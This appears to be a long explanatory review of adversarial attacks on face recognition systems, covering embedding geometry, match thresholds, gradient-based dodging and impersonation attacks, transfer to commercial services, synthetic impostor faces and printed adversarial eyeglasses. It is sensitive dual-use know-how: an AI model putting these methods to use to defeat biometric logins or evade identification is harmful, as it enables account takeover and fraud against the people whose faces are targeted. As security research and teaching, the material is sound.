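# Adversarial vulnerability of face recognition and the role of causal features

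## How a face recognition system reaches a decision, and what an attacker wants from it

Face recognition systems automatically compare face images to check that someone is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. People use them to unlock phones, banks use them to match a customer's selfie to the photograph on an identity document, airlines use them at boarding gates, and police forces run them on street cameras. Current systems use deep neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas that developers fit to millions of labelled photographs. These networks rarely err on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can cause errors with changes to an image that are too small for people to notice, or with patterned glasses and other objects worn on the face.

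### From a photograph to a score

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of face recognition, describes how much of a street camera frame remains at each stage of processing. The frame begins as about two million pixel values. A detector, itself a neural network, finds the face and marks five landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, which leaves a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. A second network turns the square into 512 numbers, called the embedding. The system compares this embedding with a stored one to produce a single number, the similarity score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system declares the two faces to be the same person.

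The later stages depend heavily on alignment. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, report that the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early network, rose from 98.87% to 99.63% when its developers aligned the faces first, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the 512 numbers in a modern embedding record, and nobody can pick out the ones that describe a nose or a jawline. Systems of the 1960s instead compared distances that a person had measured by hand, such as the width of the mouth. The geometry of a modern embedding does have a clear meaning. Developers usually scale the embedding to length one, so that it becomes an arrow from the centre of a sphere in 512-dimensional space to a point on its surface. Only its direction then matters, and the angle between two arrows measures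 how similar two faces are according to the network. The usual score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Why systems compare faces instead of naming them

A system can use the score for verification or identification. Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be and takes one comparison, such as between the face in front of a phone and the face its owner enrolled. Identification looks for the person in a gallery of stored faces and takes one comparison for each entry. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard procedures, which are to apply a cut-off to the score for verification and to rank the gallery by similarity for identification.

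A ranking always has a top entry, even when the person is not in the gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of these algorithms, therefore distinguishes uses of identification by who acts on the result. It considers a ranked list without a threshold suitable for a police investigation after an event, where a human examines the candidates. Boarding an aircraft or opening a door has to work mostly without human help, so the system needs a minimum similarity score below which it returns nobody.

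With embeddings, a bank can add a customer without retraining the network. It needs only one photograph and one stored embedding, which takes up about two kilobytes. The system treats a face as a stranger's if its embedding lies far from all the stored ones. A network could instead be trained to output a name directly, with one output for each person, and this works for a fixed list of people. But a bank that gains customers every day would have to retrain the network for each one, and the network could only identify a stranger as somebody already on the list.

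It is hard to train a network to produce useful embeddings for people outside its training data. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) proposed the training method that many systems still use. The method starts with photographs labelled by person, and the larger training set in the paper held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. During training, the network has a final layer with one direction on the sphere for each person, and the embeddings of that person's photographs should gather around it. After training, the developers discard this layer and keep only the part that makes embeddings.

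ArcFace's own contribution is the margin, an extra angle that makes the training task harder. Ordinary training pulls a photograph only weakly towards its own centre once it lies clearly nearer to that centre than to the others. ArcFace adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photograph and its own centre before calculating the training error. A photograph 40 degrees from its centre counts as 69 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it inwards until it would be nearest to its own centre even with the margin added. Deng and colleagues report that the angle between photographs and their own centres falls from around 90 degrees, when the network is still random, to around 30 at the end of training.

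*Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) gives the usual explanation for why this carries over to strangers, which is that photographs of the same person move closer together and those of different people move apart. The measurements in *ArcFace* better support the first effect. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of news photographs of people who were not in the training data, the margin reduced the average angle between a photograph and its person's centre from 34 to 28 degrees. The average angle between a person and their nearest neighbour barely changed, from 66 to 67 degrees.

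### Distance, threshold and a worked example

Many papers on attacks report a squared distance instead of a cosine. For two embeddings a and b of length one, the conversion takes one line:

D = |a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. D runs from 0 for identical embeddings, through 2 for perpendicular ones, to 4 for opposite ones. A small distance means a high similarity, so a system that uses D accepts a pair when D falls below the threshold.

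*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, tested a publicly released ArcFace model with a threshold of D = 1.432. Since D = 2 − 2 cos θ, this threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.284 and an angle of about 73.5 degrees. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the embedding of an impostor who does not resemble the target starts near 90 degrees from the target's, where D is 2. To pass as the target, the impostor's embedding only has to turn about 16.5 degrees toward the target's.

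That is less than one might expect, partly because of how the threshold was chosen. Yang and colleagues picked the value that gave the fewest errors on LFW, whose test has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. That value is too permissive for controlling access to a building. Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 67 degrees between nearest neighbours on the same collection, which falls within the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it suggests that a typical person among LFW's 5,749 would be matched to at least one other person at this threshold.

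Match thresholds vary widely across deployed and proposed systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a camera surveillance system, uses ArcFace embeddings and declares a match above a cosine of 0.35, or 69.5 degrees. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in festival crowds, also uses ArcFace embeddings but sets the threshold at 0.72, or about 44 degrees. In a small test of 200 pairs at that threshold, 93% of the matches it declared were correct, and it found 81% of the true matches. An impostor whose embedding starts 90 degrees from the target's would have to move it about 46 degrees closer to be accepted.

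### Two kinds of error

A strict setting also rejects some genuine matches, because photographs of the same person differ. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of one person that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes how demanding more similarity drives false matches towards zero and false non-matches towards 100%. For searches of a gallery, the corresponding measures are called the false positive and false negative identification rates, and the same trade-off applies.

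The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a live system in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Its staff used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. They compared the video with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' own pictures added and once without. The thresholds are on the vendor's own scale and do not convert to cosines.

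| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alerts for unlisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.20% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.52% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.00% |

Going from the loosest setting to the strictest removed all 48 false alerts and nearly tripled the misses. A larger watchlist also raises the number of false alerts, because every stored face is another chance of an accidental match. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert in about 5,700 passes with a list of 18,000 faces, and one in about 57,000 with a list of 1,800.

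The trade-off is worse when picture quality is poor. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, sorts its images by difficulty. On clear frontal faces, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs hardly overlapped, so almost any threshold between them would work. On images with covered faces, low resolution or profile views, the same-person scores dropped sharply into the range of the different-person scores, and no threshold could separate the two groups.

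Login operators care most about false matches. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST compares verification algorithms at thresholds that hold false matches to one in 100,000 or one in a million. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, sets its limits per login transaction, which may include several attempts. At the strictest level for device logins, its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) require fewer than one false acceptance in 10,000 and fewer than five false rejections in 100. For remote checks of a selfie against an identity document, the strictest limit on false acceptance is one in 3,000.

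These rates measure how often a system accepts strangers who are not trying to fool it. In FIDO's test, an "impostor" is another volunteer who shows their own face and makes no effort to look like anyone else, and the FIDO Alliance states that the resulting figure gives no information about a dedicated attack. A one-in-10,000 rate means that strangers seldom pass by chance, but it does not measure how often someone who can deliberately change their own embedding would pass.

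### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may want the system either to fail to recognise them or to accept them as a particular other person. The first goal is called dodging, which some authors call obfuscation, and the second is called impersonation.

An attacker would naturally use impersonation to get into a phone or a bank account. The system holds the owner's embedding, the thief presents a different face, and the attack succeeds if the score crosses the threshold once within the permitted number of attempts. Dodging is better suited to avoiding recognition by a police camera. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs the use of live face recognition in London. Its entry for Oxford Circus on 12 February lists a watchlist of 17,282, a threshold of 0.64 and an estimated 41,000 faces seen. The system raised nine alerts, and officers confirmed all nine as correct,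 but the log would not show any wanted person who walked past unrecognised. The force's error rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, also counts only false alerts, not misses. Successful dodging is therefore much harder to notice afterwards than successful impersonation, which leaves a victim.

Yang and colleagues regard impersonation as generally harder than dodging, which can be explained geometrically. An impersonator has to reach the region within 73.5 degrees of a given target, which covers far less than a billionth of the surface of a 512-dimensional sphere. A dodger only has to leave the region around their own stored photograph, and nearly every direction leads out of it.

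The threshold affects how hard dodging and impersonation are. Suppose a wanted person's face on camera normally lies 40 degrees from their stored photograph. At the loose LFW threshold of 73.5 degrees, a dodger has to add 33.5 degrees and an impersonator has to close 16.5. At *Drishti*'s 44 degrees, the dodger has to add only 4 and the impersonator has to close 46. Tightening the threshold against impersonation therefore makes dodging easier, just as it reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. These angles don't show how much an attacker must change an image to turn its embedding by, say, 16 degrees, which has to be measured by experiment.

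### What the attacker knows

Researchers also sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the distance to a chosen reference photograph. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Yang and colleagues describe a common workaround, in which the attacker computes the attack on a substitute model and counts on the altered image also misleading the real target, an effect called transfer. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, the semi-white-box attack, in which the attacker needs full access only to train a program that generates altered images.

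Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that attackers have white-box access in practice, because companies seldom publish their parameters. That describes banks and phone makers fairly well, but it applies less to systems built from public components. Deng and colleagues released their trained models and code through a project called InsightFace, which *City Sentinel* uses for its face recognition. Anyone who wants to attack such a product can download a similar network, and perhaps the same one.

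## Small changes to the pixels

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how to alter a photograph so that its embedding moves in a chosen direction. With the networks commonly used around 2020, changing pixel values by one or two grey levels out of 255 was often enough to cross the match threshold, and a person would not notice the change.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

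An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes against a model and keeps within a stated size, and that alters the model's decision. Write x for the attacker's photograph, x′ for the altered version and r for the reference photograph that the system compares it with. D(x′, r) is the squared distance between the two embeddings. Yang and colleagues state the two attacks as follows:

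Dodging: choose x′ to maximise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Impersonation: choose x′ to minimise D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For dodging, r is another photograph of the attacker, such as the one on a watchlist. For impersonation, it is a photograph of the target. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. It is set so that the altered picture still shows the same person.

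The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Yang and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of values to make networks with different input sizes comparable. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If an attacker changes each of them by one grey level, both norms equal 1. If the attacker changes only one value, by 200 levels, the scaled ℓ2 norm is about 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is 200. An ℓ∞ budget therefore limits the attacker to a faint change spread over the picture, while an ℓ2 budget also permits a strong change in a few places.

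### Following the gradient

The attacker's main tool is the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast D rises as that value increases. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, and the same software can compute them for the pixels. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of D)

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, upwards where an increase raises D and downwards where an increase lowers it. Impersonation reverses these directions. This would be the best possible use of an ℓ∞ budget if D were a linear function of the pixels, but D is nonlinear, so its gradient changes as the picture changes.

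The iterated form therefore takes many small steps. After each one, the attacker computes a fresh gradient and clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps, each 7.5% of ε. On their ArcFace model, the median change needed for dodging fell from 1.97 grey levels with one step to 1.53 with 20. A common variant, the momentum iterative method, adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, so that quirks in a single gradient have less effect on the search.

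### Why an embedding needs its own attack

Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, networks that choose among fixed classes such as "cat" and "truck". An attack on a classifier needs no second picture, since it only has to raise the score of any wrong class above the right one's. A face recognition network in use has no class scores, because its developers discard the layer that produced them. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* that developers often do not publish that layer.

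Yang and colleagues consequently had to rewrite a well-known method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which works on class scores. Their version for dodging minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − D(x′, r), 0)

where δ is the match threshold and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is positive only while D is below the threshold. Once the two photographs no longer match, it vanishes, and the calculation goes on shrinking the change. This gave the smallest successful ℓ2 changes of all the methods in the benchmark.

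Because the attack works with distances, the target can be anyone whose photograph the attacker has, including people who were not in the training data. For the same reason, success depends on the pair of photographs and on the threshold, so an image that passes against one picture of the target may fail against another.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how well a dodging attack carries over to other photographs of the same person. They used LowKey, which is meant to protect social media pictures from face recognition by altering each one so that its embedding moves away from the original. The embeddings of a clean photograph and its altered version had an average cosine of −0.58, or about 125 degrees. The average was −0.25, or 104 degrees, between the clean photograph and altered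 versions of nine other pictures of the same person. The effect was weaker for these other pictures, but they still lay further from the clean photograph than a stranger's usually would.

### How small the changes were in RobFR

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, RobFR, dates from 2020 and 2021 and remains a useful baseline. It covers 15 undefended networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. The main results come from the 6,000 pairs in LFW. Tests on frames from YouTube videos, pairs of frontal and profile views, and 6,000 pairs from the million-image MegaFace collection led to similar conclusions.

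The benchmark reports the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed budget and how that share grows with the budget. It also reports the median smallest change needed for an attack to succeed. To find this, the researchers searched for the lowest budget at which the attack worked on each pair. With the iterated attack under the ℓ∞ norm, the median was between 0.77 and 1.78 grey levels for all 15 networks. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so in practice an attacker would change pixel values by one or two.

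Impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, although Yang and colleagues call impersonation the harder attack in general. The lenient thresholds probably explain much of this, since they leave an impersonator less distance to cover than a dodger. The one exception, FaceNet, had a stricter threshold of about 65 degrees. But the threshold is not the whole explanation, since a network trained with the AM-Softmax loss had an even stricter one and impersonation still took a smaller change than dodging.

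Yang and colleagues also asked whether more accurate training methods had made networks harder to attack. They trained five copies of one network design, each with a different loss, the formula that training minimises. The table gives the median of the smallest ℓ∞ changes, in grey levels, with which the iterated attack succeeded. I converted the thresholds to angles.

| Training loss | Accuracy on LFW | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
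|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (no margin) | 99.6% | 70.0° | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 68.8° | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 62.7° | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 77.1° | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 73.9° | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Compared with plain softmax, the four margin losses improved robustness to dodging by at most an eighth of a grey level, and all of them did worse against impersonation. The table is not enough to rank the losses, because AM-Softmax and CosFace use the same formula, yet their dodging results differ more than any others. Details of training therefore matter at least as much as the choice of loss. The comparison does support Yang and colleagues' finding that better accuracy did not bring substantial robustness.

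The design of the network mattered more, and larger networks were modestly more robust to attack. With CosFace's loss, dodging required a median change of 1.59 grey levels for a ResNet50 with 40 million parameters, against 1.28 for a ShuffleNet with 1.5 million.

Later designs have not removed the weakness. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for a white-box dodging attack on seven networks, including a Swin transformer and MagFace, a newer margin method. Transformers process a picture as a set of patches that exchange information, whereas the older convolutional networks slide small filters across it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of work on general images, finds that early claims that transformers were more robust often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

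### Transfer to a network the attacker does not have

All the medians above assume white-box access. Without it, an attacker has to rely on transfer from a substitute network. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) measures how often this works between four well-known networks. The table shows the success rates for impersonation with the momentum method. On the diagonal, the substitute and the target are the same network.

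| Computed on | Tested on FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 23.9% |
| SphereFace | 27.9% | 100% | 81.0% | 47.5% |
| CosFace | 29.5% | 74.2% | 100% | 49.7% |
| ArcFace | 29.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% | 100% |

Dodging attacks transferred better than impersonation attacks. From FaceNet to ArcFace, for example, dodging succeeded in 45.4% of cases and impersonation in 23.9%. A perturbation computed on a network other than the one under attack moves the embedding in a somewhat wrong direction, which hinders impersonation far more than dodging. Yang and colleagues' remark that impersonation is harder holds in this transfer setting.

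Attacks transfer best between similar networks. In RobFR, the public versions of SphereFace and CosFace share a network design, which is consistent with their high transfer rates in the table. FaceNet differs from the other three in both design and training, and attacks transfer poorly to and from it.

Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, found the same pattern indirectly with newer networks. They attacked software that replaces the faces in a video with synthetic ones and uses ArcFace to represent identity. They measured how often a recognition system could still match the result to the original person, at thresholds that let one stranger in 1,000 pass. Without an attack, the average match rate was 0.2%. Perturbations computed on ArcFace itself raised it to 20.1%. Those computed on ElasticFace, CosFace, AdaFace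 and MagFace, which like ArcFace place faces on a sphere and compare angles, raised it to between 4.3% and 8.9%. Those computed on FaceNet raised it to only 1.7%, no better than those from a network trained to recognise everyday objects. Switching the attack from angles to straight-line distances barely changed the results, so the mismatch with FaceNet comes from what the network has learned and can't be fixed by choosing another distance.

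Yang and colleagues, and Li and Shao, offer a similar explanation for the limits of transfer. Both groups plotted which parts of a face most affected each network's output, and the maps differed between networks. An attack computed on a network that responds mainly to the eyes will mostly alter the eyes, so it has less effect on a network that responds mainly to the mouth. The evidence is a small number of example maps, so the explanation is plausible, but how much of the gap it accounts for is unknown.

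Zhou and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting. A perturbation fitted to one network exploits that network's peculiarities, much as a network trained on too few photographs learns the peculiarities of those photographs. Using more varied substitute networks helps, just as more varied photographs help in training.

Results on commercial services support this, but unevenly. Yang and colleagues computed attacks on four public networks, with a budget of 8 grey levels, and submitted the images to Microsoft's service. Dodging succeeded in 76.7% of cases and impersonation in 65.0%. Tencent's service resisted better, but they still did not consider it reliable. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which visibly change one part of the face. Patches computed on FaceNet alone succeeded in 3.5% of cases on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. When the patches were computed on several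 substitute networks, the rates rose to 75.5%, 19.5% and 5.5%. The paper suggests that Face++ may use a design similar to one of the substitutes. If so, a service's resistance to transferred attacks depends partly on how unusual its network is, which outsiders usually cannot check.

Attacks may transfer even less well between different types of network. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, attacks do not easily transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction.

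### The steps before the network

Even an attacker who has the same network as the target system may not know how the system prepares its pictures. Croft and colleagues isolated the effect of this preparation by using the same ArcFace model for the attack and the test, and changing only the software that finds and crops the face. They ran LowKey and two other dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities, with seven face detectors.

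When the attack and the system used the same face detector, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. With different detectors, the rate fell as low as 22%. A different crop shifts and rescales the perturbation before it reaches the network, and also changes which parts of the face most affect the embedding. MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace produced similar crops, and attacks computed with any one of them succeeded at least 98% of the time with the other two. Over a wider comparison, though, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much strength the attacks lost.

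The lowest success rates all came from systems that used OpenCV's detector. Against systems with Dlib's detector, every attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, even where the perturbation had lost much of its effect on the embedding. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, which affects these comparisons. They also chose lenient thresholds, at which 5% of strangers pass. Strict thresholds make dodging easier, so the attacks would probably survive a change of detector better in a system that controls entry to a building. A strict threshold would make impersonation harder, but the study did not test impersonation.

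Resizing mattered much less than cropping. The researchers compared four ways of shrinking a picture to the network's input size, and it made little difference if the attack used a different method from the system.

The perturbation can also shift the detector's crop. In the main experiments, Croft and colleagues kept the crop from the original photograph. When they reran the same detector on the altered photograph, the crop moved slightly, and the average cosine for LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30. White-box results on pre-cropped pictures therefore overstate what an attack achieves against a complete system.

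A system is still only weakly protected when attackers don't know its detector, because they can prepare for several at once. When Croft and colleagues computed the perturbation over a mixture of detectors and resizing methods, LowKey's success rate against a system with OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%.

### Faces that are not altered photographs

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic faces that Amazon's face comparison service accepted as a chosen person, although the faces looked like somebody else. These faces do not fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation. An attempt counted as a success only if the service declared a match and an automatic classifier found a trait in the synthetic face that the target lacked. For instance, a face made to match a woman had to look male to the classifier.

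The attack exploited the confidence scores that the service returns, which partly reveal where the target's embedding lies. At the service's default confidence threshold of 0.8, the success rate was 93.9% in the best of eight settings and 66.6% in the worst. At 0.99, the level Amazon recommends for police use, the rate reached 13.7% in the main experiments and 41% on a set of celebrity portraits. The researchers also made synthetic profile pictures from their own selfies, which passed the live face check of several dating apps.

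It also exploited the geometry of the embedding space. Kim and colleagues propose that the embeddings of faces with a shared trait, such as all male faces, contain a smaller sphere inside the large one, much as the equator is a circle on the surface of a globe. Suppose this smaller sphere extends in k of the 512 perpendicular directions. The squares of an embedding's 512 coordinates add up to one, so for a randomly placed embedding each direction accounts for 1/512 of the total on average, and k directions account for k/512. The cosine between the embedding and the nearest point on the smaller sphere is the square root of that share:

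cos θ ≈ √(k/512)

With k = 100, the cosine is 0.44, so the sphere of male faces would have a point about 64 degrees from a typical woman's embedding. That is within the 73.5-degree threshold of RobFR's ArcFace model. A threshold of 44 degrees would require about 265 directions. With so many dimensions, some face with the wrong traits almost always lies much closer to the target than a random impostor does.

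The calculation is sound for targets spread evenly over the sphere, but real faces are not evenly spread. The existence of the smaller spheres is also a conjecture, though Kim and colleagues consider it confirmed, mainly because pictures generated from mixtures of, for example, male embeddings still looked male. That is reasonable support for the few traits they tried, and the success rates against Amazon's service add to it.

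*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, suggests that the uneven spread of embeddings helps the attacker. Using 100 well-chosen directions, the researchers could approximate real embeddings with an average cosine of 0.64, an angle of 50 degrees. With evenly spread embeddings, the angle would be 64 degrees. This and other improvements raised the success rate at Amazon's 0.99 level to between 92.8% and 96.9% on three collections. The researchers also tested three recent public networks at thresholds where one stranger in a million would pass, which were angles of 56 to 59 degrees. The attack succeeded in 33% of cases on ViT-KPRPE, a transformer, and in up to 89% on the two convolutional networks. Some synthetic faces scored higher than a genuine second photograph of the target. This time the researchers did not require the faces to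 differ from the target in a trait, and they support their claim that the faces look unlike the targets with examples only.

### Whether the change has to be small

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, define an adversarial example as a deliberately altered variant of an original image. A synthetic face has no original, so there is no change to measure against a budget. Zhou and colleagues divide adversarial attacks into restricted ones, which keep to a budget, and unrestricted ones, which do not, so a synthetic face can count as an unrestricted attack rather than a different kind of forgery.

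The second usage makes more sense given the purpose of the budget, which is to guarantee that a successful attack has caused a mistake. Without a limit, an impersonator could replace their own photograph with the target's, and the system would be right to declare a match. Changes of at most two grey levels cannot turn a photograph of one person into a photograph of another, so the correct answer stays the same and any change in the system's answer must be an error. A small budget is a convenient way to guarantee this, but there are others. In the 2025 study, the differing trait provides the guarantee. If the target is a woman and the synthetic face looks like a man, a match is wrong however the picture was made.

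Shapira and colleagues' attack lies between these cases. It starts from a real photograph but makes visible edits, such as ageing the face slightly or changing its pose. The researchers limit how much the attack can alter the internal code from which an image generator produces the face, so that a person would still recognise the subject. The change in grey levels can still be large.

An attack that visibly edits a face may still succeed because of faint pixel changes. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate, an earlier attack of this type, lost much of its success after JPEG compression, which removes faint pixel patterns but doesn't change a person's apparent age or pose. DiffPrivate had apparently added an ordinary small perturbation along with the visible edit.

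With a pixel norm, anyone can check whether an attack stayed within its budget and compare two networks by the smallest change that fools each. Without a budget, whether a synthetic face "looks like somebody else" depends on a classifier or a human judge, and neither study by Kim and colleagues reports a test in which people compared the faces. It is therefore useful to reserve "adversarial perturbation" for changes within a budget and to use "adversarial example" for any input computed to make a model err. If a developer reports that a network withstands every change of up to 8 grey levels, that result doesn't show whether it withstands a synthetic face, which may differ from every photograph of the target by far more.

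## Printed glasses, patches and other physical artefacts

A person in front of a camera can change their appearance but not the pixels it records. The light, the camera and the alignment software then alter how that appearance reaches the network. An adversarial artefact is an object with a pattern computed to change the network's decision despite these alterations. Researchers have made adversarial glasses, patches, masks and face paint. Most of the trials below involved three to twenty volunteers under controlled conditions, and success varied widely with the wearer, the network and the goal of the attack.

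### Strong changes in a small area

Changing pixels by one or two grey levels is enough to fool face recognition in an image file, but such small changes are lost in printing. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) found that an attack allowed to alter a whole face in the file always succeeded, changing each pixel by 1.7 levels on average. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in caused an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about 13 times the size of the perturbation. Such a faint pattern would also be nearly impossible to apply to a real face.

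The usual solution is to make strong changes in a small area. The attacker chooses an object, such as a pair of glasses, gives it any colours and leaves the rest of the face alone. The perturbation budget limits the area of the change rather than how much each pixel can change. The glasses in the 2016 study covered about 6.5% of the aligned picture.

The attacker cannot adjust the pattern after printing it, so it has to work in whatever conditions they meet. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity from cameras, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) write that changes in viewpoint, distance and light can weaken the pattern, as can the camera's lens distortion, noise, colour correction and compression. They add that patterns computed without a model of the camera lose much of their effect when a real camera photographs them.

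An attacker must also escape the notice of any bystanders. A thief unlocking a stolen phone at home can wear anything, but a traveller at a staffed border gate has to avoid looking suspicious. Wei and colleagues note that even for methods designed to be inconspicuous, researchers mostly argue that people won't notice them and do little to measure whether they do.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

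Sharif and colleagues printed patterned frame fronts on paper and fixed them to ordinary glasses. The attack was white-box, so they could follow the network's gradient as in an attack on an image file. They added three requirements to the calculation. One pattern had to work across many photographs of the wearer, so that it did not depend on a single expression or head position. Its colours had to change smoothly, because cameras do not capture sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels reliably. They also had to be colours that a printer can produce. For impersonation, the whole problem reads:

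minimise Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over photographs x of the wearer, r is the pattern on the frames and t is the target. The loss is small when the network gives the target a high probability. TV, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. NPS, the non-printability score, is high when the pattern contains colours outside the printer's range. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight smoothness and printability relative to the attack's success. For dodging, the attacker maximises the loss for the wearer's own identity instead.

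The networks in the physical tests chose from a fixed list of people, unlike the embedding systems that banks and phones use. One list had 10 people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The other had 143, the three wearers and 140 celebrities. The researchers built both networks from an existing network that could recognise 2,622 celebrities, and trained only a new final part on about 40 photographs per person. The two networks named the right person in about 97% of ordinary test photographs.

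The three wearers were the paper's first three authors. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the target's probability also passed a threshold of 0.85 for the 10-person network or 0.90 for the 143-person network.

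| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in at least 80% of photographs for every wearer, but wearer C needed larger frames against the 10-person network. The standard frames had failed in every one of his dodging photographs, so he wore a pair that covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, so it still identified him when he wore a patterned pair.

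Impersonation rates ranged from 16.13% to 88% on the 10-person network. On the 143-person network, two impersonations worked in every photograph and one in 16.22%. Recognising more people gave the larger network no obvious protection, but each wearer had only one randomly chosen target per network, so the study cannot separate the effect of network size from that of the pairing. Photographs from one session are also very similar, so the impersonation results are closer to six observations than to a few hundred. With thresholds, two of the six impersonations failed completely. Without a threshold, a success rate of one in six could still be enough to enter a system that allows unlimited attempts, as the researchers point out.

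The fixed lists make it harder to apply the impersonation results to a phone or a border gate. The network's probabilities add up to one across the people on its list, so a face that resembles none of ten people can still receive a high probability for one of them. An embedding system can reject such a face as a stranger's. At its threshold of 0.90, the 143-person network also wrongly accepted 0.4% of people who made no attempt to fool it, about 40 times the rate that the FIDO Alliance allows at its strictest level for device logins.

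Any pair of thick frames also hides part of the face. The researchers compared photographs of people wearing the patterned frames with photographs of them without frames, so the dodging rates reflect both the pattern and the covering of skin around the eyes. In a separate test on image files, randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge the commercial service Face++ in several pictures. The impersonation results are better evidence that the computed pattern matters. Covering part of a face might stop a network from recognising someone, but it would be very unlikely to make the network pick one randomly chosen target in 88% of photographs.

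Sharif and colleagues also impersonated people on Face++ without access to its network, using only the names and confidence scores it returned. The attack worked for all four pairs of people in each of three runs, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134 depending on the pair. For this test they added the glasses to the images digitally rather than printing them, and the service again chose from only ten people.

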